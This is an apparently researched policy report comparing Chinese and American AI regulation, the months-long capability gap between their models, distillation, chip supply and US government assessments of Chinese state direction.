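The campaign against technology companies between 2020 and 2022 best shows how much abrupt official action can cost companies in China. Alibaba was worth about $850 billion in late October 2020, days before regulators stopped its affiliate Ant from going public. Two years later it was worth less than $200 billion. America's Nasdaq index, which consists largely of technology companies, was at nearly the same level on both dates, so a worldwide fall in technology shares does not explain the loss. Covid lockdowns, a weak economy and new competitors explain some of it.

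Ant's valuations give a narrower estimate. Investors had been ready to buy its shares at a valuation of about $315 billion. In July 2023, Ant bought back some of its shares at a valuation of about $79 billion, 75% lower. In the meantime, regulators had forced it to hold more capital and change its lending business, and part of the earlier valuation may have depended on risks that they were right to stop.

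The effect on new companies is less certain. The Financial Times, citing the data company IT Juzi, reported in 2024 that the number of start-ups founded each year in China had dropped from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. But the decline began before the campaign, and the figures for recent years are too low because IT Juzi finds many companies only once they raise money. Foreign investors did leave Chinese venture capital, but American policy and China's slowing growth also gave them reasons to go.

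The campaign may even have helped AI. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argued in *Agility over Stability* (2022) that Beijing used it to push the big internet companies away from shopping and payments and towards core technologies such as AI and driverless cars. Alibaba and Tencent now spend heavily on AI, but American technology companies made the same shift after ChatGPT's release without a crackdown, so the campaign was hardly necessary for it.

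The US government can also act abruptly. On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over safeguards on the military's use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military contractors and their partners to end all commercial activity with the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The export controls on Fable came less than four months later.

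Anthropic sued, and in August Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". No Chinese court has made a similar ruling for Ant, Didi or Manus. But Anthropic waited six months for the ruling, and Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official said on 3 September that the company was still a designated risk.

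American companies still have better protection because they can criticise official decisions in public, sue and sometimes win. China's interventions have also affected many more firms. But the gap has narrowed since 2025, and foreign customers who lost access to Fable overnight have learned that American models also carry political risk.

### Are China's rules lenient in practice?

Angela Zhang doubts that China's AI rules are as strict as they look. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she argues that the measures give the Chinese public little protection and serve mainly to signal to companies, investors and local officials that the government wants the industry to grow. She argues that the state has little reason to be strict because it is also an investor in AI, a supplier of data and computing, and a customer. She expects this leniency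 to give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones, at the risk of accidents that regulators would be slow to prevent.

Much of what has happened supports her view. Regulators softened the 2023 measures and have since approved hundreds of services, and the government dropped a general AI law from its plans. Developers can publish model weights before a chatbot passes review. China still relies largely on promises to address catastrophic risk.

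Her argument is weaker for political content. A model that refuses a third of political questions is evidence of active regulation, and the Cyberspace Administration also runs campaigns against services that skip the filing. In October 2026, the registration requirement for technology exports added friction in the area where Chinese developers had been freest. Chinese regulators appear lenient about dangers that fall mainly on consumers and strict about those that affect political control or the ownership of important technology.

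There is also little evidence yet for the competitive advantage that Zhang expected. Chinese models have improved greatly since 2023, but so have American ones, and for most of that time American developers did not need approval. Zhang also compared China with Europe, and a Chinese start-up may well face less regulatory friction than a European one but more than an American one.

### Would American rules hand China the lead?

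In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that regulatory friction was not lower in China. They wrote that Chinese developers mostly followed American research, were short of advanced chips and had to satisfy demanding censors. They estimated that the best Chinese language models were two or three years behind, and concluded that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead. Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, was rejecting an argument that OpenAI later made to the White House.

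Their estimate of the gap did not last. DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 within months of o1's release, while the censorship rules were in force, which shows that those rules were not heavy enough to keep a strong team far from the frontier. Part of the burden they described also disappeared soon after they wrote. The April 2023 draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, but the final measures required only effective steps to improve the data.

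The same evidence supports their main conclusion. If Chinese developers could advance under a licensing system, American ones should be able to cope with publishing a safety framework. Since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to release leading models, and the best-documented delays came from federal security officials. This is a weak test of regulation in general, because SB 53 requires so little. A law that required approval for each model, or made developers liable for everything users did with one, could have a much larger effect.

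In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, goes further and argues that abandoning safety rules to win a race would leave both countries worse off. He tests three assumptions behind what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice": that a lead gained through speed lasts, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that racing ahead makes a country safer.

Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If rivals catch up that fast, gaining a few months by dropping a safety rule matters little. But a short lead can matter in cyber security, where the first country with a new capability can repair its own software before others learn to attack it. American models also still lead in late 2026, so the gap did not keep closing at that rate.

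His evidence on innovation comes largely from environmental regulation. He argues that strict standards for cars did not destroy the industry and helped to create Tesla and BYD. Pollution limits create a market for cleaner cars, but a rule against certain political answers does not lead to a better chatbot that customers want to buy. The example is more relevant to safety testing, because a hospital or bank may pay more for a model it can trust.

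The third part of Abiri's argument, his warning that deregulation would leave dangerous capabilities unchecked, has held up best. In 2026 an administration committed to deregulation held back two companies' models after Anthropic announced that Mythos had unusual hacking abilities. Officials had no statute designed for the purpose, so they used export controls, which led Anthropic to shut out American users as well as foreign ones. A published procedure for testing such models might have caused less disruption.

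Both countries have moved toward more regulation, contrary to the downward spiral in Abiri's title. American states passed new laws, the US government began reviewing frontier models, and the Chinese government proposed licences for exporting them. Both governments still talk about winning, but each has added controls when it saw a threat to its own security.

### The answer depends on what a company is doing

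Regulatory friction is higher in China for releasing a chatbot to the public. It delays a new service by months compared with the United States, and China's political rules continue to apply after launch. The difference has been small for developers that only train models or publish their weights. China's proposed export licences and Washington's unpublished framework could increase friction for the most capable models in both countries.

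American developers have heavier legal duties on catastrophic risk, but complying with them costs little compared with training a frontier model. Copyright is a more serious disadvantage for American developers, because a single settlement can cost more than a start-up can raise. Chinese law on personal data is stricter in its wording, but there is too little evidence about its enforcement against model developers to say that it costs Chinese developers more.

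Building a data centre is usually easier in China than in the United States, so Huang's complaint is justified on that point. But US state AI laws have almost nothing to do with the problem, and overriding them would not resolve grid connection problems or local opposition.

The risk of a sudden official order remains greater in China than in the United States. Such orders have cost investors in China hundreds of billions of dollars, and companies there can expect little help from the courts. The US risk rose sharply in 2026, and how far it falls will depend on whether the government publishes its rules for reviewing models and obeys court rulings against it.

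## How far behind are Chinese models, and how much of the gap is due to the state?

In 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about three to eight months, depending on the model and the test. State support has probably helped to close the gap and state constraints have probably slowed some developers, but nobody has measured the net effect.

### Measuring a gap in months

A capability gap in months is the time between an American model's release and the release of the first Chinese model that scores at least as well. Measuring it requires a common scale, because models soon score near the maximum on any single test. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

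Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, came out on 25 March 2025 and scored 144.03. DeepSeek's updated R1, released on 28 May, fell short of that score with 141.75. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking passed Gemini with 145.26 on its release on 25 July, so by this measure China was four months behind.

The measured gap depends heavily on which American model is used for comparison. OpenAI's o3, released three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 146.76. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 all came out later that year and scored between 144 and 146, so by December Chinese models had trailed o3 for more than seven months. The scores are also uncertain by two points or more in each direction, so the updated R1 may in fact have matched Gemini after only two months. An average over many models is more reliable than a comparison of any one pair.

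The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a similar method with its own tests. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 400 points above it should solve about 91% of them.

### How the choice of test changes the result

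Developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks when it announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. These scores support both the claim that Moonshot had overtaken a leading American model and the claim that it was still behind.

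A model's training data may also have included the test questions or very similar ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes both a well-known public programming test and a private one that CAISI wrote, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another language.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
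| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (public science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public programming test and 36 points behind on the private one. Training on the public questions or similar ones could explain part of the difference. The public gap may also be smaller because strong models already score near the top of that test and have little room to pull ahead. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found that it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

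Unreleased models distort the comparison in the other direction. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. A comparison of public releases leaves it out, which makes the American lead look smaller than it was. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but outsiders can't tell how good they are.

### The latest results

Since the start of 2026, several groups have published estimates of the gap in months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, before its work on GLM-5.2. Edwards and Emberson applied Epoch AI's index to open-weight models in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). For *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of the index limited to cyber security. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs its own hacking tests and published new results in *Kimi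 K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Raschka counted the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Source and subject | Date | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 2023 to December 2025 | All Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
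| Edwards and Emberson, general ability | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, general ability | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, general ability | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, cyber | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, cyber | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general ability | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
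| UK AISI, cyber | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 months |

The rows in the table use different tests and models, so together they don't show a trend over time. The trend is mixed among groups that repeated their own measurements. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six between spring and summer. UK AISI's cyber estimate fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. In December, the institute said the gap had "broadly held" since July. Epoch AI's figure for open-weight models rose from three months in October 2025 to four.

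A lag measured in months can also fail to reflect a recent jump at the frontier. Edwards and Emberson found that open-weight models were 8 index points behind on average. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress at that rate, but the measured lag was only four months. When an American company releases a much better model, the difference in scores grows immediately, while the lag in months grows only as time passes without a Chinese equivalent.

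Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a very different impression, stating that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". According to Business Today (2026), DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, and Anthropic's top model led by 2.7% in March 2026. A month later, CAISI put DeepSeek's newest model eight months behind.

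Most of the disagreement comes from expressing the gap as a percentage. The AI Index compares ratings on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. The best models were rated about 1,500, so a 2.7% gap is roughly 40 points, and by the rating formula users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Because the scale has no natural zero, Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating and shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. The AI Index is good evidence that ordinary users often can't tell the best models apart, but it doesn't show much about how they compare on the hardest tasks.

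Other percentage estimates have the same weakness to varying degrees. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). China Daily put it at about 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

### Where the gap is small

China leads in open-weight models. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, and Kimi K3 surpassed it on hacking tests a month later. The lead is also spread across several developers, and *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, counted at least seven Chinese developers with strong systems and open weights.

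Chinese models are also usually cheaper. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of American rivals, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) put Kimi K3's at 40% less. But a low price per token does not guarantee a low price per task, because a weaker model may need more tokens or more attempts. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models performed worse than American ones and cost more, and that one small American model did comparable work for 35% less on average.

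Chinese models have many users in the United States because of their low prices and open weights. The House Committee on Homeland Security found that American companies already use them widely, but that much of this use is hard to track because a company can download a model, adapt it and rename it. Jin and colleagues looked for evidence of use in software projects, scientific papers and patents. American and Chinese developers took up new Chinese models at similar rates just after release, but growth levelled off sooner among the Americans. Researchers in the two countries mentioned Chinese models about equally often. American patents hardly mention them, perhaps because companies' lawyers prefer not to name them.

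In cyber security, the gap has become small enough to worry American officials. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, and had warned that such abilities would spread, but independent tests support the comparison. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users.

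### Where the gap is wide

The United States is furthest ahead in total compute. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Private investment in AI is similarly uneven, with $285.9 billion in the United States, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of the AI Index. The same summary lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones.

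The strongest systems are American too, though some analysts thought otherwise for a few weeks because of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

A week after K3's release, British and American government testers published results that did not support him on cyber security. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), each model attacked a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never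 took full control, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The tests were preliminary and covered only one field, and K3 may have been closer in others.

K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, came out in October and matched Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three newer simulations. Anthropic had released stronger models by then, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November. So Chinese developers reach each level of capability after American developers have already passed it.

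### Talent and engineering

Some of the progress clearly comes from good engineering. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, wrote on his site Interconnects that Moonshot's K3 had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. He credited Moonshot's steady work on known ingredients, such as data, algorithms, architecture and training tools. KrASIA reported that Zhipu raised its score on a hacking benchmark from 24.4% with GLM-5.2 to 54.4% with GLM-5.3 without changing the base model. The company attributed the gain to more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from graded results.

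Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Chinese teams can partly make up for having less training compute. Alibaba released Qwen3-235B Thinking 13 days before OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI used about 14 times as much compute, though this estimate is speculative. Qwen3 scored less than 5 points lower, a gap equal to about four months of progress at the frontier. This efficiency may reflect skill or copying. Following also takes fewer resources than leading, because a developer who knows that a method works can skip the failed alternatives.

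Many of these engineers trained in China. A 2025 study by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, traced the careers of about 200 researchers listed on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked abroad. Public universities educated most of them, so analysts may be citing the same facts whether they credit talent or the state. Funding universities is public policy, but it is different from directing what a company builds.

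### Distillation from American models

The House committees concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" depends on distillation, in which developers train their models on the outputs of American models. They wrote that federal investigators had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic identified the companies from technical traces that outsiders cannot check, and it has an interest in stricter controls on these competitors.

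Jernite and colleagues object that American companies attribute Chinese results to distillation even though the companies' own records show minimal access, and they point to the DeepSeek figures in particular. A rough calculation supports their objection. If each of the 150,000 exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have obtained 750 million tokens. It trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 20,000 times as many.

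That comparison understates what distillation can do, since developers mostly use copied answers late in training, when a small amount of good material has a large effect. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning skills on to smaller models. Anthropic recorded less than a fifth as many exchanges with Claude for DeepSeek, but about four times as many for Moonshot and 16 times as many for MiniMax. The objection is therefore strong for DeepSeek but weak for the other two. These counts also include only the accounts Anthropic caught on its own service.

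Even 13 million exchanges are not enough to produce a frontier model. The developer still needs a strong base model and the compute to train it, and it can copy a skill only after an American company offers a model that has it. Distillation therefore better explains how a follower stays a few months behind than how it could take the lead. American companies are now trying harder to block distillation, which may show how much Chinese developers relied on it.

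### Chips at home and abroad

Chinese developers usually name compute as their main limit. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. In its technical report on V3.2, the company wrote that less training compute had left the model with narrower knowledge than the leading closed models. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while American companies could devote far more to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less.

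Figures on global compute support developers' claims of a shortage, even though developers have reasons to stress it. The shortage gives them an excuse for late models, and stressing it may persuade Beijing to let in more Nvidia chips. Their behaviour also supports the claims, since they have rented American chips abroad despite the legal risk.

Moonshot's reported expectation of longer waits between major models gives a rough idea of how far losing those foreign chips would set it back. If the time between releases went from six months to twelve, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. Moonshot's average lag would then grow by three months, assuming each model was still equally close to the frontier at release. That is broadly consistent with *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed 2026), which reported that Chinese models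 might fall up to nine months behind under chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### Open publication

Chinese developers also learn from one another. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes an architecture close to that of DeepSeek-V3, and Zhipu later adopted a DeepSeek method for handling long texts with less computation. Each company can therefore use its scarce compute to try things its rivals have not. American developers can read the same papers, but they publish less about their own best models than China's leading laboratories do.

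The state has encouraged this openness but did not start it, and American chip controls may have encouraged it too. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub more often around major American policy announcements. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. They describe this as an association, and other events in the same weeks could have contributed.

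### What the state adds and takes away

State support probably helps smaller developers most. Public investment may have helped Zhipu keep operating, although DeepSeek became one of China's leading developers without state shareholders.

State constraints are easier to connect to a delay. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips took months, at a time when Chinese models were only four to eight months behind. Beijing has also kept 600,000 Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which would raise Chinese companies' compute by about 13%. If that compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the pace at which worldwide additions have grown since 2024, the companies will need roughly seven weeks to add the same amount in other ways. The import policy therefore probably accounts for only weeks of the gap, unless a single developer would have received a large share of the chips.

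Official priorities may also lead developers to put less effort into frontier models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus have led Chinese developers to compete in other ways. Beijing's AI Plus strategy, for instance, sets targets for how many people and businesses use AI, but not for beating American models on benchmarks. A company that builds a cheap model for factories may be doing what officials want even as the measured gap grows.

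### Why nobody can yet say how much is due to the state

A sound way to estimate the effect of state support is to compare similar developers with and without it, before and after it began. Suppose two start-ups are both nine months behind the frontier and a city invests in one of them. Two years later, the supported company is five months behind and the other is six. An analyst who looked only at the supported company would credit the city with narrowing the gap by four months, but the other company narrowed its gap by three months without help, so the estimated effect of the investment is one month.

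Comparing state-supported and unsupported developers of frontier models is difficult. The state tends to invest after a company has succeeded, as it did at DeepSeek, so supported companies would look better even if the money had no effect. Unsupported companies also benefit from public universities, subsidised power and the open models of supported rivals, so their performance is a poor guide to how they would do without the state. China has only about seven to ten serious developers, and estimates of a single model's lag can differ by several months, so only a very large effect would be detectable.

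Timing also makes the state's effect hard to isolate. Within about eight months in 2026, DeepSeek took its first state money, moved much of its service to Huawei's chips and faced new American limits on foreign compute. If its next model is late or unusually good, any of these changes could explain it.

No published study appears to have overcome these problems. The economic research on Chinese state support mostly covers companies that have never built a large language model. Jin and colleagues studied responses to American policy, not the effects of Chinese support.

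Rules that affect only some developers offer a better chance of measuring the state's effect. Since late 2025, data centres with state funding have reportedly had to use domestic chips, while private ones have had more freedom. Researchers could compare developers that rented from each kind before the rule, and see whether their release dates and scores diverged afterwards. They would need to know where each company trains its models and on how many chips, which Chinese developers rarely disclose. Companies that use smuggled or rented American chips have a particular reason not to disclose this.

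## How do US assessments weigh state direction, and where do they disagree?

Most American assessments treat state direction as a strength for China, but they disagree about how it works. Some point to plans that spread AI through factories, some to money that keeps cheap models on the market, and others to laws that could force a company to cooperate. In response, some officials want to cut off China's supply of chips and chipmaking machines, while others think this would not address China's main advantage.

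### The main assessments

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, produced two of these assessments in 2026. *Two Loops*, a March staff paper by USCC analyst Luong (2026), argued that open-weight models and factory data reinforce each other. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) followed on 18 November. Its eighth chapter, "Silicon to Sovereignty", covers China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to model weights.

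Two more assessments came from the House of Representatives. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, covers how China gets chips, machines and model capabilities from abroad. It dates from April and was in circulation by the 17th, although the Indian news agency ANI presented it as a new investigation on 17 November, in *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had used the same contrast between buying and stealing at a hearing on 16 April, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*. The committee's joint report with the House Committee on Homeland Security, on American companies' use of Chinese models, came out in November.

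OpenAI's March 2025 letter to the White House is a company's view, but it made the accusation of state control unusually bluntly.

| Assessment | What the state does | Main evidence | Effect on China | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luong, March 2026 | Promotes open models, cheap power and AI in factories | Model counts, downloads, policy documents | Strength, with weak spots in data and applications | Support practical uses of AI, set standards, measure adoption |
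| USCC annual report, November 2026 | Seeks control from chips to models | Comparisons of chips, use of foreign data centres | A threat, but China is still short of compute | Conditions on chip exports, security checks on Chinese models in sensitive uses |
| House Select Committee, April 2026 | Seeks a supply chain that foreigners cannot cut | Trade figures, criminal cases, press reports | Still dependent on Western supply | Bills on machines, chips and cloud access |
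| House joint report, November 2026 | Backs cheap open models with policy and capital | Records from three US companies, classified briefings, Chinese documents | Strength | Build an American alternative, trace where Chinese models run |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Subsidises and controls DeepSeek | Chinese law, but no figures on subsidy | Strength | Override state AI laws, protect training on copyrighted work, restrict some Chinese models |

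### Open models and factory data

Luong's argument involves two cycles. In the first, Chinese developers publish their weights and charge little, so programmers around the world adopt the models, adapt them and share their own versions. Chinese laboratories then build on those versions and on one another's work. In the second, factories, warehouses and robot makers install small models adapted to a single task. Using these models produces data that nobody can collect from the web. Engineers use that data to improve the models, which then have more uses.

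The state supports both cycles. It set up a National Data Administration in 2023, subsidises electricity and the use of AI, and lets companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets. Small models need few advanced chips, so Luong concludes that American export controls restrict the first cycle but have little effect on the second.

The evidence for the first cycle is good. By the end of 2025, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models to Hugging Face, and seven of the ten most downloaded models there in one month that autumn were Chinese. It is less clear how much of this the state caused. Luong writes that state funding and policy support "correspond with" a rise in the number of Chinese open models from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025. But the American total rose from 213 to 622 over the same period, a larger increase in absolute terms, and the US government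 had no policy of promoting open models for most of it. In China, open models already outnumbered closed ones in 2023, two years before the AI Plus strategy. Luong accepts that nobody knows whether China's openness is a real preference or a response to the shortage of chips.

There is much less evidence for the second cycle. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved just over 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. This shows that the system helped the factory, but not that the factory's data improved a model that anyone else could use. Chinese law also restricts the sharing of personal data between companies. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie wrote in the People's Daily in 2025 that the country's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered".

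The Commission nevertheless put more weight on data as the year went on. In August it published a report arguing that American AI companies had largely used up the open internet while China was systematically collecting data from businesses and machines, according to Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). Its vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, said the most important recommendation was that Congress draw up a national data strategy. This would be an American version of the policy the Commission was warning about, and no one had yet measured how much that policy had helped Chinese developers.

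Luong also reports figures that do not support the argument. American models received 93% of the world's visits to language-model websites in August 2025. That December, ChatGPT's site had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek's had 451 million. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, though its Chinese data was less complete. These figures do not refute the second cycle, because a country can use AI heavily in factories and lightly at home, but they do mean that China's lead in practical use is still a forecast.

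### China's dependence on foreign suppliers

The House Select Committee on the CCP reached a very different conclusion a month after Luong. It said China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without foreign machines, memory, cloud services and model capabilities. The committee saw this dependence as an advantage that Washington was failing to use.

The committee first notes that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the main foreign suppliers of chipmaking machines. China's share of the Dutch company ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet machines grew from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. These machines print circuits less finely than ASML's best. Chinese companies also use American chips without importing them. The committee cites reports that ByteDance was installing about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a local cloud company, in a project worth more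 than $2.5 billion.

These facts show that China depends on foreign supply, but some of the committee's numbers understated how many chips Chinese companies had. It repeated an estimate by US officials that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, whereas SemiAnalysis put Huawei's shipments that year at 805,000. Part of the difference comes from components made abroad. The committee itself reports that TSMC had produced nearly three million processor dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that passed them to Huawei. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so these would be enough for about 1.5 million chips. An estimate of domestic production is therefore a poor guide to how many chips Chinese developers could buy in 2025.

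The committee also misjudged Beijing by assuming it would take whatever chips it could get. In April the committee expected Nvidia's H200 to become a major source of compute for China, because Chinese authorities had approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and more than 400,000 chips might follow. Seven months later, Beijing was still holding back about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

The committee's account is hard to reconcile with a strong claim about the benefits of state direction. China has planned for chip independence since at least 2015, and if its AI industry could not survive without foreign supplies, those plans have not achieved their main aim. The USCC reached a milder conclusion in November. In *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, Stan (2026) quotes the commission's finding that the compute gap was "substantial, largely due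 to U.S. export controls". Chips from Huawei and its rival Cambricon still trailed those from Nvidia and AMD, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

Both bodies want tighter controls. The committee asked Congress to pass six bills. One of them, the MATCH Act, would extend limits on key chipmaking machines to all of China. Another, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department treat cloud access like an export. The committee also wanted an immediate licence requirement for cloud access, and the Commerce Department introduced one for large users in November.

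The USCC wants companies that export AI chips to China to certify that the sales will not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The certification would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and chip packaging. The Commerce Department had already made similar promises a condition of H200 licences in January, so the proposal would mainly put that condition into law, and a later administration could not easily drop it.

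Luong's paper and the annual report can both be right, since a shortage of chips can slow the training of large models while small ones spread through factories. But the annual report's argument is a reason for Washington to enforce the controls it has, while Luong's is a reason to put more effort into getting American manufacturers to use AI, perhaps by extending the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme for AI in science, to industry.

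### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

OpenAI focused more on compulsion than on chips or factories, warning that the Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models or hand over users' data. Chinese intelligence law makes the warning about data reasonable for anyone who uses DeepSeek's own app. But OpenAI also made the stronger claim that DeepSeek was "state-controlled", and gave no example of an official deciding what the company built or released.

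OpenAI's recommendations would have helped it whether or not DeepSeek was under state control. A federal override of US states' AI laws would have cut its compliance costs. Legal protection for training on copyrighted work would have helped it defend against lawsuits from authors and newspapers. OpenAI also wanted the closest US allies to ban Chinese models that violated privacy or created security risks, and such bans would have removed a cheap competitor from those markets.

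OpenAI's letter is weak evidence about DeepSeek as it was in March 2025. It better illustrates how a company can use a security concern to argue for policies it would want anyway. OpenAI's argument could still be right despite its interest in those policies, and the claim of subsidy is closer to the truth now that state investors own part of DeepSeek.

### What is Beijing trying to achieve?

Several analysts think American officials misjudge the nature of the contest. Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee in April 2026 that China was working on everything from chips to applications. Chan said its policymakers wanted to use AI as a powerful tool and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. If so, a ranking of the best models leaves out much of what the Chinese state is trying to do.

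The adoption targets in AI Plus support Chan's description of policymakers, but that description may not apply to companies. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, for example, has said that AGI is his goal.

Translation adds to the confusion. The draft of China's current five-year plan calls for exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators often render as "artificial general intelligence". Luong points out that Chinese documents use the term for AI with broad abilities, without implying that it equals human intelligence. An American official reading the standard translation could mistake a sentence about useful general-purpose software for evidence of a race to AGI. Still, many Chinese scientists believe that AI will reach human-level ability by learning from robots and other physical systems, so a policy of using AI widely could also lead to AGI.

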